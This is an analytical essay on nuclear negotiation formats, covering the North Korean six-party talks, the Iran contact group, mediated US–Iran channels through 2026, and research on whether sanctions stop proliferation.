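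Aoki (2010) points out that none of the six-party agreements had settled whether inspectors could take samples. Arms Control Today reported that the agreements did not even require a verification protocol, and North Korea insisted that verification belonged to a later phase. In July the United States proposed inspections throughout North Korea, which refused and then stopped disabling Yongbyon.

Hill went to Pyongyang in October and returned with a narrower agreement covering the declared sites at Yongbyon. Washington took North Korea off the terrorism list on 11 October. A month later the North Korean foreign ministry said that the written agreement did not mention sampling and that it would do only what was in writing. The State Department then acknowledged that Hill had obtained only a verbal understanding.

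Diplomats complained that Washington had not consulted its Asian allies enough before Hill's deal. For the December meeting, Japan, South Korea and the United States coordinated their positions and demanded a written commitment on sampling. Hill and Kim met in Singapore beforehand but could not agree. In Beijing, the delegates failed to agree on a Chinese draft, and Hill told reporters, "We have not achieved our goal," according to PBS (2008). North Korea had completed about 80 percent of the disabling work and received about the same share of the promised energy aid.

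The six parties never met again. North Korea warned that any UN response to a rocket launch would provoke a hostile reaction, then launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Renounces Talks*. The Security Council criticised the launch. On 14 April North Korea announced that it would "never again take part in such talks", and it expelled the monitors. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

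### Was the format to blame?

In 2005 Pritchard proposed that the United States and North Korea negotiate bilaterally, with all six parties approving the results. From 2007 the governments did roughly that, and it worked better than the earlier approach. North Korea shut down Yongbyon and removed about 6,100 of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. But the dispute over samples grew out of one of those bilateral deals, so a two-party format would not have prevented it. Agreements that Washington and Pyongyang made alone also collapsed, including one in 2012 that lasted just over a month.

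The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Six Heads are Better Than Two When It Comes to North Korea* (2018) defends the six-party format and claims that the talks ended because of unfortunate circumstances, not a major roadblock. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in December 2008, when the talks stopped because the delegations disagreed on a specific and important question.

Grzelczyk argued in 2007 that frequent meetings were making the parties more cooperative. She compared the talks to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by cheating once but both players do better by cooperating over many rounds. Events in 2008 seemed to support her view. But repetition encourages cooperation only if the players can detect cheating, and North Korea would not agree in writing to the sampling that would have helped the other parties detect it.

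Side issues wasted a lot of time. The bank dispute stalled the talks for more than a year, and Japan's stance on the abductions left a gap in the fuel aid. Yet by November 2008 North Korea had recovered its money and was off the terrorism list, and it still refused to agree in writing to sampling.

Weak Chinese pressure is a better explanation. China hosted the talks and was North Korea's patron. It wanted the talks to continue, and it worried that a crisis would send refugees across its border. Pritchard observed that as long as North Korea kept saying it was willing to attend, the other parties were unlikely to support a confrontation, even if the talks achieved nothing. China voted for much harsher UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017, and North Korea kept its weapons. But North Korea had an arsenal by then, so this does not prove that similar pressure would have failed in 2005.

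Moon also blames South Korea, whose government went from helping the talks to obstructing them after Lee Myung-bak became president in 2008, and the Obama administration, which was slow to engage. Obama took office after the December meeting failed, so his inaction can't explain why the talks broke down, though it can help explain why nobody revived them.

North Korea may never have intended to give up its bombs. During the talks it denied having an enrichment programme, then admitted to one in June 2009. American officials also concluded that it had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. In early 2009 North Korean officials said they wanted recognition as a nuclear-weapon state and would not trade their weapons for diplomatic relations and aid.

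But disabling Yongbyon was a real concession, since American officials thought restarting the reactor could take up to a year. North Korea seems to have been willing to trade away its future plutonium production but not the bombs it already had. With the same offer, a different format for the talks probably would not have changed that. A better offer might have, but North Korea wanted cuts in American forces around the peninsula, which Washington refused to negotiate.

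### The group that negotiated with Iran

Iran also faced a group of outside powers, and that group reached a detailed agreement with it. The group began with Britain, France and Germany, whose foreign ministers went to Tehran in October 2003 and persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. The three countries could offer trade and technology, but they could not lift American sanctions or promise that the United States would not attack. Iran rejected their main offer in August 2005 and resumed some of the suspended work. The United States, Russia and China joined the group in 2006, after the IAEA's board had reported Iran to the Security Council.

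For the next two years, the United States helped write the group's offers but did not attend its meetings with Iran, because it insisted that Iran first suspend enrichment and Iran refused. Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, carried the offers. An American diplomat sat in on one meeting in July 2008, and the Obama administration dropped the condition in 2009. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, described the prospects for a settlement as stalemated from 2006, with renewed hope by 2009.

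Once American diplomats attended the talks regularly, Iran could ask the government behind the most damaging sanctions what it would give in return for limits. The deal still took another six years, during which sanctions became harsher, Iran elected a president who campaigned on ending its isolation, and Washington accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. American participation was probably necessary, but these changes may have mattered just as much.

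The group negotiating with Iran held together even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It included all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any text they agreed on could pass without a veto. Russia and China had a reason to stay because they could soften sanctions resolutions before a vote. An EU official coordinated these talks, whereas China, North Korea's patron, chaired the talks with North Korea in Beijing.

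The agenda was also narrower than in the Korean talks. Israel and Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rivals, were not at the table, whereas Japan had taken part in the Beijing talks and raised North Korea's abductions of its citizens. Excluding Iran's rivals made an agreement easier to reach but harder to keep. Israel campaigned against the 2015 deal, and when Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, he complained that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region.

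A 2018 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay cites the Iran nuclear deal as evidence that multilateral arrangements are more resilient, because the other members continued with the deal after the United States left. Those members kept meeting, but they could not replace the relief from American sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019.

### A party that attends but refuses the subject

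On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for an unprecedented summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Trump's stated goal was denuclearization (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). China hosted the meeting although it had consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arms.

Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They did not agree to any reductions or announce arms-control negotiations. The declaration also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Trump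 said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 warheads each, while China had about 600. If all three halved their arsenals, China would have about 300 warheads, the United States roughly 2,600 and Russia roughly 2,700. A common ceiling at China's level would require the other two to scrap nearly nine in ten of their warheads, while one at their level would let China build thousands more. So China has a reasonable objection to the simplest formulas. But its arsenal is also growing, so it can expect a better bargain if it waits.

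The summit gave Trump a public success and required little of China. The promised dialogue could still be useful, because governments can agree to warn one another of missile launches or set up crisis hotlines without limiting warheads. China's foreign minister said working-level officials would continue to coordinate.

The three-power format also left out governments with a stake in the outcome. European leaders met in Berlin the same day to show support for Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". He was referring to the 1945 conference at which three leaders shaped post-war Europe. Three powers would struggle to settle the war in Ukraine without Europe, though they could still limit their own warheads.

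### When to use each format

Two states should negotiate alone when they control most of what the deal requires and need secrecy or speed. They should still consult any allies who will have to pay for the deal or live with its consequences.

A contact group makes more sense when the state wants things from several governments, or when a patron could undercut the pressure on it. The Korean and Iranian cases suggest keeping the agenda narrow and choosing a coordinator other than the patron. The government that the state most fears, or most wants something from, should attend the meetings itself. Much of the bargaining will happen in private bilateral meetings, so the organisers should get everyone's consent to them at the start. China failed to do this in April 2003.

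A regional forum is useful for keeping states talking when other contacts have broken down. A universal conference is better for making a rule that will apply to everyone, if the participants have years to work on it. Neither is a good place to bargain with one determined state.

If a government will attend but won't discuss the limit, changing the list of participants is unlikely to help. The other participants can start with a related subject where that government has something to gain, or change what it stands to lose if it keeps refusing.

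## Reaching a government that will not meet directly

Choosing the right participants is not enough if two of them refuse to meet. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in April 1980, and since then other countries have carried most of the messages between the two governments.

Some governments refuse direct talks because meeting an opponent can look like recognising it as legitimate. Meeting can also be risky at home. Iran's leaders have spent decades denouncing the United States, so a minister who shakes an American envoy's hand gives his rivals something to use against him. Some governments also distrust the talks themselves, and Iran has grounds to, since it came under attack twice within nine months while negotiating with Washington.

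Other governments set conditions for meeting. In November 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Washington must show it genuinely wanted an agreement and take confidence-building measures before even expert-level talks, according to *Iran Ready for Expert-Level Talks With US on Reopening Hormuz* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States has set conditions too. For example, it once demanded that Iran halt enrichment before it would join the nuclear talks.

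An intermediary is most useful when a government refuses to meet because of diplomatic recognition or domestic politics, since the two sides can then bargain without appearing together. An intermediary that can hold money or confirm that each side has done what it promised can also ease distrust. If a government wants payment, the intermediary can find out how much, but someone must still provide the money.

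### Five substitutes for a meeting

The channels below are ordered roughly from least to most contact. A protecting power is a third country whose embassy looks after one state's interests in another.

| Channel | How a message travels | Who can deny it | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting power | Its embassy hands over a written note | Hard to deny once published, easy to keep secret | Tone, follow-up questions, sometimes proof of who wrote it |
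| Shuttle mediation | An envoy flies between capitals | Either side can call a proposal the mediator's own idea | Days per exchange, and the original wording |
| Proximity talks | Mediators walk between delegations in one building or city | Both can deny having met, but not having negotiated | Hours per exchange, and casual conversation |
| Back channel | Officials make contact in secret, often face to face | Both governments, until someone leaks | The views of allies and officials who don't know |
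| Meeting inside a larger forum | Delegates talk at an event both attend anyway | Either can call it a courtesy or deny that it happened | Preparation, and often an agreed account |

Shuttle mediation and proximity talks are forms of indirect talks, in which a third party carries messages between sides that do not meet.

Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington used the Swiss embassy to urge Iran not to escalate. This channel suits a short warning but not a complicated offer. In May 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran passed on a paper proposing talks on Iran's nuclear programme, its support for armed groups and American sanctions. Officials in Washington could not tell how much of it came from Iran's leaders rather than the ambassador, and they did not take it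 up.

Indirect talks are also slow. Suppose an exchange takes ten minutes across a table, an hour between two hotels and three days between two capitals. Twenty exchanges would then take a little over three hours at the table, 20 hours between the hotels and two months between the capitals. A mediator can save some of that time by carrying several proposals at once, but only if both governments trust the mediator to choose among them.

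### Algeria and the hostages, 1980–81

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held 52 of the Americans for 444 days. Early in 1980 two lawyers, one French and one Argentine, worked out a release plan with Iran's foreign minister. It failed because Ayatollah Khomeini, whose word was final, would not back it.

By the autumn Iran had more reason to settle. Iraq had invaded in September, and Iran now had a parliament that could take responsibility for a deal. On 2 November the parliament approved four conditions: a promise not to interfere in Iran, the release of its frozen assets, an end to legal claims against it, and the return of the late shah's wealth. Iran asked Algeria to mediate.

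Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, took the American reply to Algiers, and Algerian diplomats took it on to Tehran. The diplomats also questioned each side about what it meant and explained to the Iranians the legal limits on an American president, who could not, for example, confiscate the shah's property without going to court.

The settlement of 19 January 1981 consisted of declarations by the Algerian government that Iran and the United States each accepted, so Iran did not have to sign a joint treaty with a country it called the Great Satan. Algeria also solved the problem of which side would act first. The United States moved $7.955 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran then let the hostages leave, and once Algeria certified that they had gone, the Bank of England could release the money. Iran received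 about $2.9 billion at once, and the rest went to repay its bank loans or stayed in reserve for disputed ones.

If Iran had kept the hostages, the United States could have recovered the money. But this arrangement worked because the main exchange could be finished in a day. A promise not to build a weapon has to be kept for decades, so it can't be settled in a single bank transaction.

### Oman's back channel, 2012–13

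Oman gained some goodwill with the American and Iranian governments by helping to free three American hikers whom Iran had jailed. In July 2012 it hosted a secret meeting in Muscat between Iranian diplomats and two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, but the meeting achieved little. In March 2013 William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, led a larger team to Oman and signalled that the United States might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits.

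The talks sped up after Iran elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013. By November the two sides had drafted much of an interim nuclear agreement, which Iran and the contact group concluded on November 24. The channel was the same in 2012 and 2013, but Iran's government and the American position on enrichment had changed. Those changes probably contributed more to the agreement than the secrecy did.

Secrecy let the American and Iranian governments explore concessions before opponents at home could attack them. It also annoyed America's partners, who learned about the secret talks late. When the wider group negotiating with Iran met in Geneva in early November, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to the draft agreement, and the group tightened it before agreeing.

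### Vienna, with the Americans across the street

President Biden wanted to rejoin the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans because they had given up their seat by leaving the deal. Enrique Mora of the European Union chaired meetings of the remaining members in one hotel, while the American delegation stayed in another across the street. European diplomats carried drafts and questions between the two hotels.

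By March 2022 the text was nearly complete. Then Russia demanded written guarantees that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine would not affect its trade with Iran, and Mora suspended the talks. Russia soon said it was satisfied, but other disputes remained. Iran wanted Washington to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations and to assure Iran that the next president would not abandon the deal again. The EU circulated what it called a final text in August, but by September the talks had stalled.

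The format slowed these talks and gave Russia a chance to hold them up. But meeting the Iranians in person would not have let Biden bind his successor any more firmly. Trump's return to office in 2025 suggests that Iran was worried about a real risk.

A smaller exchange did succeed in September 2023, when Iran and the United States each freed five prisoners and $6 billion of Iranian oil money moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said that Qatar had agreed not to release the money for now. A guarantor that depends on one side for its security, as Qatar depends on the United States, may not be able to guarantee much.

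### Five rounds in 2025

In March 2025 Trump sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a letter through the United Arab Emirates. Iran replied through Oman, whose foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, then mediated talks in Muscat and Rome between Araghchi and Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff. Trump announced them as direct talks, while Araghchi called them indirect. Araghchi and Witkoff spoke briefly at the end of the first round, so each government could give its public the version it preferred.

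Oman could not make up for an unsettled American position. In April Witkoff suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to a low level, and a day later he said it had to eliminate enrichment. Iran insisted that it would continue. A sixth round of talks was planned for 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran two days earlier. TASS's *Top diplomats of Oman, Iran discuss situation around Iranian nuclear program* reports that the five rounds ended without result. No one can know whether the mediators could have found a compromise on enrichment.

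### War, ceasefire and memorandum

The two governments resumed talks on 6 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

Pakistan, which borders Iran and has close ties with both Iran and Saudi Arabia, became the main go-between. On 5 April it proposed a 45-day ceasefire in two phases. Iran rejected the plan and offered ten points of its own, but on 8 April the two sides agreed to stop fighting for two weeks. Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led delegations to Islamabad that weekend for talks that Pakistan moderated, but the delegations failed to reach a deal. Washington then blockaded Iranian ports but extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

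Two months later the mediators had a memorandum for both presidents to sign. It was signed separately in Versailles, Tehran and Islamabad on 17 June. The memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran says exchange of messages with U.S. continues through mediators* (2026).

The first follow-up round, in Switzerland, ended with a joint statement and a roadmap. Pakistan led the mediation with Qatar's support, according to Sputnik's *Pakistan at the Center of US-Iran Peace Talks in Switzerland* (2026). The pairing made some sense. The Jerusalem Post's analysis *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* cited Qatar's experience as a broker and Pakistan's location, army and renewed influence in Washington.

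The agreement soon collapsed over control of the strait, The Times of Israel reports. The ceasefire ended on 8 July, when the United States resumed its attacks. Iran moved to close the strait again four days later, according to News' *Iran says reopening Hormuz ‘not difficult’ if US accepts Tehran’s conditions* (2026). The United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July.

Each side accused the other of cheating. Xinhua's *Iran confirms received proposals from mediators, says diplomatic channel still active* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry said it had followed a rule of "commitment for commitment" until repeated American violations led it to stop. Trump said of Iran, in a quote carried by Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks*, "We make a deal, and then they break the deal the next day." Pakistan and Qatar could carry these accusations back and forth, but neither seems to have had a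 role like Algeria's in 1981, when it held the money and certified that Iran had kept its side of the deal.

### Seven steps, then two days

The UN General Assembly in September gave both governments a reason to be in New York. Araghchi met officials from at least 24 countries there, according to Ynet's *Iran makes diplomatic push at UN with 24 meetings* (2026), so one more conversation might not have attracted much attention.

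The two sides described that conversation differently. Witkoff said that mediators had shuttled between the delegations all day. Iran's state broadcaster reported that Araghchi had met Witkoff, at Witkoff's request (The Tribune's *Steve Witkoff says US-Iran talks were "promising, constructive"* (2026)). In 2025, by contrast, the Americans had called the talks direct and the Iranians had denied it. Iran's government has less to fear from admitting to a meeting if it can say that the Americans asked for it.

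Iran used the occasion to present a seven-step plan that it said could reopen the strait within seven days. The United States would end its blockade, Iran would reopen the strait, and Washington would allow Iranian oil sales and cancel its new sanctions. Talks on other matters, including the nuclear programme, would follow.

Trump publicly rejected the plan on 26 September. The next day Tehran said that American negotiators had not formally replied (The Irish Times, *Iran awaits official US response after Trump rejects Hormuz deal, minister says*, 2026). In October Araghchi claimed that Washington had accepted Iran's conditions but wanted to add some of its own (EconoTimes, *Araghchi Says U.S. Accepted Conditions for Seven-Day Hormuz Plan, Sought Additions*, 2026). These statements may be less contradictory than they look. If American envoys told the Qataris that they could accept the plan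 with nuclear limits added, Iran could describe that as acceptance and Trump as rejection.

On 25 October Qatar gave Iran a draft of its own, which a senior Iranian official dismissed as unacceptable. After more talks with the Qataris, Iran said its seven steps could be completed in two days, with the United States meeting Iran's conditions on the first day and Iran reopening the strait on the second. Araghchi later offered to cut the gap to two hours.

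Shortening the timetable did not resolve the main dispute. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nuclear talks could resume only after Iran had verified that its conditions were met, according to *Iran says US peace contacts continue as Qatar talks end* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Washington wanted the nuclear programme on the agenda from the start. The blockade is its main source of pressure on that subject. *Trump rejects Iran’s seven-day ceasefire plan* in Hürriyet Daily News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump's advisers thought more economic pain would bring better terms. Iran has a similar reason not to reopen the strait early, since keeping it closed puts pressure on Washington.

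Each side showed in July that it could reimpose its own measure within days, so lifting it first would be less of a sacrifice than either claims. But Iran also wants at least $12 billion of its frozen assets, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026), and Washington could not easily get that money back. An account like the one Algeria held could ensure that the strait opened before the money moved, but it could not settle what happens to Iran's uranium.

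Profile also cites the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, whose unnamed source called the uranium the main obstacle. Washington reportedly wants a detailed plan for eliminating Iran's enriched uranium and a written guarantee that Iran will not resume enrichment. Iran refuses to send the material abroad. Some compromise may be possible, because Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that his country was willing to dilute the material and accept verification (JNS's *Trump: Iran’s seven-day truce proposal ‘not acceptable’* (2026)). Diluted uranium would be further from weapons grade, though Iran could enrich it again if it still had working centrifuges.

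The diplomacy continued through November without a breakthrough. Qatar's prime minister met Trump and Vance in Washington, Araghchi in Turkey, and then Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, in Berlin. Ghalibaf claimed that the Americans had also asked Vladimir Putin to persuade Iran to talk to them directly. The White House did not answer reporters' questions about the claim, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran claims US asked Russia to mediate between Tehran and Washington* (2026).

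Mediators also had to work out which Iranian official to believe. Araghchi said in November that the June memorandum was "no longer on the table", but that its principles might still be useful. Days later Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said that the memorandum remained the basis for dealing with Washington (Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*). On 29 November Araghchi reported no new developments in the talks (Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi: No New Developments in US Talks With Iran*).

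### North Korea does not answer

North Korea can reply to Washington through its UN mission in New York, through Sweden, which represents American interests in Pyongyang, or through China, which talks to both governments. Trump tried several routes in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 he said he expected to meet Kim Jong Un that year and that Kim had responded to his outreach. By October, however, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Washington had received no response about a meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026).

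American officials reportedly discussed declaring a formal end to the Korean War and opening liaison offices, a step towards diplomatic relations. They also considered a statement that would ask North Korea to limit nuclear and missile tests, without recognising it as a nuclear state or demanding that it dismantle its programme. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* attributes these details to unnamed officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. An administration official denied that there had been any push for a summit, and the White House said its policy on denuclearisation had not changed.

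Trump spent several days in Asia in November, ending at the Shenzhen summit, but Kim did not come to meet him. Trump blamed a full schedule. State media reported that Kim visited a ski resort, a sacred mountain and a naval university that week.

The Journal did not report which North Korean conditions Washington had rejected. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean scholar of the North, doubted that there had been any concrete contacts. He told AFP that Kim had probably concluded after the failed 2019 Hanoi summit that the United States could not be trusted, whoever was president (The Standard (2026)). Another scholar, Koh Yu-hwan, said that a proper summit needs envoys and working-level negotiations, and that without them Kim had no reason to take part in a photo opportunity.

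The United States was also sending mixed messages. Weeks before the trip it joined South Korea and Japan in reaffirming the goal of "complete denuclearisation", which contradicted any private message to Kim that he might keep his weapons for now. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, thought that North Korea wanted a "costly public signal". Trump had cut back military exercises with South Korea in August, but Panda thought this was not enough.

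Russian and Chinese support makes it easier for Kim to wait. Russia gives North Korea economic and military help in return for its part in the war in Ukraine, and China is expanding trade with it. Koh adds that the country raises money through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Fuel and aid from the American side were worth more to North Korea when it had fewer alternatives. Liaison offices offer little to a government mainly interested in sanctions relief or recognition as a nuclear power.

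North Korea also made sure to speak with its patrons before they met Trump. A senior party official visited Beijing in early November, and Kim's closest aide saw Putin in Moscow on the 16th. Washington has sometimes asked China to help arrange talks, but China has little reason to use its influence for a meeting it might not control.

Kim may even get better terms by staying silent. Between August and November, if the reports are right, Washington moved from smaller exercises to considering a statement that did not demand disarmament, and North Korea gave up nothing in return. Waiting is harder for Iran because the blockade costs it money every day. That difference in pressure probably explains why Iran answers messages and North Korea doesn't, though North Korea's arsenal also makes an American attack less likely.

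### What an intermediary can add

Intermediaries can save face for both sides, as Algeria did by issuing the 1981 settlement in its own name. They can also test terms. When Iran dismissed Qatar's draft in October 2026, it did not formally refuse an American offer, and the United States had not publicly made a concession. An intermediary that both sides trust to hold what they are trading can also guarantee the exchange.

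Mediation by itself doesn't create terms that both governments prefer to no deal. Suppose one government would pay up to 10 for an agreement and the other would accept anything above 6. In public, the first offers 4 and the second demands 14. A mediator who learns their real limits can propose 8. But if the second government needs at least 12, no deal is possible unless the mediator contributes at least 2. Rich mediators sometimes contribute. Even then, both governments have an incentive to lie to the mediator about their limits.

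Mediators have their own interests. Iranian drones and missiles have repeatedly hit Gulf states during the war, and in late October unidentified objects struck a Qatari gas tanker. Qatar therefore stands to gain from reopening the strait even if the nuclear dispute is unresolved. Its foreign ministry has said that partial progress is valuable if it prevents bloodshed (Qatar Day, *Qatar Continues Efforts to Revive US-Iran Talks*, 2026). That position is reasonable, but a government concerned mainly with the uranium should expect Qatar to draft proposals that favour a partial deal.

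### When talks are only buying time

A government may keep indirect talks going because it wants to finish a weapon, wait for an election or put off an attack. Several signs should make the other side suspicious:

- Its proposals change in timing or wording, but never in what it would give up.
- Its envoys cannot say who has approved their offer, or its officials disagree about which text is under discussion.
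- It reopens points that the mediator had already settled.
- It refuses even a small, reversible pause in the activity that the talks concern.
- Its replies slow down as an outside date approaches, such as an election or the completion of a new plant.

Iran's conduct in late 2026 fits some of these. It cut its timetable from seven days to two without dropping any conditions, and its officials disagreed about the memorandum. In September, Trump said the Iranians were waiting for the American midterm elections, according to Israel National News' *Witkoff, Kushner hold indirect talks with Iranian mediators*. But Iran's demands stayed the same after the elections on 3 November, even though delay was hurting it, which suggests that it meant them.

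The United States also had reasons to stall. Trump reportedly told aides in September that he expected to resume bombing after the elections, and his administration was counting on the blockade to weaken Iran in the meantime. A mediator who suspects that either side is stalling can propose a small exchange with a short deadline. Here, Iran might let inspectors count its enriched uranium while the United States let a fixed number of oil cargoes leave. A government that wants an agreement may still haggle over the number of cargoes. If a government rejects every version, the mediator has evidence that it is stalling, which another month of messages might not have provided.

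## Using sanctions

Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel in order to change another government's policy. They are the usual way to make delay harmful to a government that is stalling, which may then reconsider. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes them from trade wars, which are disputes over commerce itself, and from economic warfare, which tries to weaken an enemy's armed forces by shrinking its economy. By that definition, a sanction that impoverishes a country without changing its policy has failed.

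### How sanctions can work

Some sanctions deny a programme the goods it needs. An embargo on vacuum pumps or high-strength steel makes centrifuges harder to build, however determined the government is. American export controls on advanced AI chips rest on the same idea. These sanctions mostly delay a programme, because the target can smuggle the goods, find another supplier or learn to make them.

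Other sanctions harm the country until its government decides that the weapon isn't worth it. Jacob (2023), who studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, argues that sanctions can change a country's policy only by limiting its resources or by affecting its motives. A civilian nuclear industry gives outsiders more to threaten. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power were no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because they were more vulnerable to sanctions.

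Sanctions can also split the elite, if exporters and bankers who are losing business turn against the policy, or lead the public to protest against the government. Pape is sceptical because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the country's interests, modern bureaucracies are good at finding substitutes for imports, and an unpopular elite can shift the costs on to its opponents. Bekaj warns in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation* that foreign pressure can even strengthen an authoritarian government by letting it pose as a victim.

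Finally, punishing one government may warn others. A sanction can do this even if its target never gives in, so a government should decide which effect it wants before judging the results. Its aim may also be only to show that it has responded, which Davenport lists alongside deterring, constraining and coercing.

### Choices in the design

Threatening sanctions costs almost nothing if the threat works, but the target has to believe it. Writing the penalty into law makes the threat more believable because officials then find it harder to make exceptions, though they still make them. The United States set aside its nuclear dispute with Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistan's help.

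UN sanctions bind every member, but their sponsors usually have to weaken them to avoid a veto. National sanctions can be faster and harsher, but the target can still trade with countries that don't join them. Secondary sanctions prevent some of that trade by making foreign banks choose between doing business with the target and keeping access to the American market. But they annoy allies and work poorly against banks too large to cut off safely.

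The total embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused so much civilian suffering that governments turned to targeted sanctions, such as freezing the assets of named officials or banning particular goods. The sanctions scholar George Lopez, in the book Davenport reviewed, argues that severe measures against whole sectors such as banking rarely succeed and often make the target more resistant. The pressure on Iran before 2013 is the obvious counterexample to his argument.

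Negotiators should not offer sanctions relief that someone else controls, but governments tend to neglect the question of who can lift a sanction. The Security Council needs a new resolution to end UN sanctions that have no expiry date, so one permanent member can keep them in force, as the United States and Britain did with Iraq. The European Union usually has to renew its sanctions by unanimous vote, so one member can end them by refusing to renew them. An American president can revoke executive orders but may need Congress to repeal sanctions written into law.

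### Forty successes or five

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott made the best-known attempt to measure how often sanctions work. They scored each case for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third, as successes. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) later expanded the database to 174 cases.

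The count influenced policy. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take a year or two. The United States and its allies went to war the next month.

Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five, about 4 percent of the original 115 cases. He found that force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of the disputes. In eight others, he saw no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were impossible to judge.

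Elliott defended the original study, and the argument continued in *International Security* under the title *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap between the counts comes from how they treat mixed cases. If a government gives way because its economy is failing and an army is massing on its border, sanctions can get part of the credit under the original study's method, while Pape credits force. Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve by themselves, but it is more useful for a negotiator with several tools available to know whether sanctions help. Pape also rechecked only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the total but not raise it.

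Sanctions over nuclear weapons have a similar record. Bekaj writes that among the states under major nuclear sanctions, only Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes voluntarily, and he puts the success rate at 20 to 30 percent. That rate may be too high, since South Africa's leaders had other reasons to disarm. But these counts leave out governments that never started a programme because they feared sanctions.

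### Miller's study of the missing cases

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) attributes much of the decline to American law. In 1976 Congress began requiring penalties for countries that took certain steps towards a weapon, which made the threat of sanctions more believable.

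The effect of that threat should depend on how much a country needs the United States. Suppose two governments each value a weapon at 30 units. Sanctions would do 80 units of harm to the one that relies on American trade and protection, but only 20 to the other, which is isolated.

| Government | Cost if sanctioned | Expected cost when sanctions are 20% likely | Expected cost when sanctions are 80% likely |
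|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on the US | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Isolated from the US | 20 | 4 | 16 |

While sanctions are unlikely, both governments start a programme, because their expected losses of 16 and 4 are less than the 30 the weapon is worth to them. Once the law makes sanctions likely, only the isolated government starts one. Washington then sanctions it, but it carries on because it loses only 20. So imposed sanctions nearly always fail, even though the threat of sanctions has stopped the dependent government.

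Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the government misjudged them. A dependent government that started a programme when sanctions were only 20 percent likely will stop when it faces the full cost of 80. Miller thinks this happened in South Korea and Taiwan, which had begun their programmes before the new laws. An isolated government may also stop if other countries join the sanctions and raise its cost from 20 to, say, 45. Miller thinks this explains the concessions that Iraq and, for a time, Iran made.

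Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, measuring their dependence on the United States by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. He found that dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions laws were in place. He also compiled a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes and found that those imposed since the late 1970s had been ineffective at halting work already under way. In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) concluded that deterrence largely explained the decline in new programmes.

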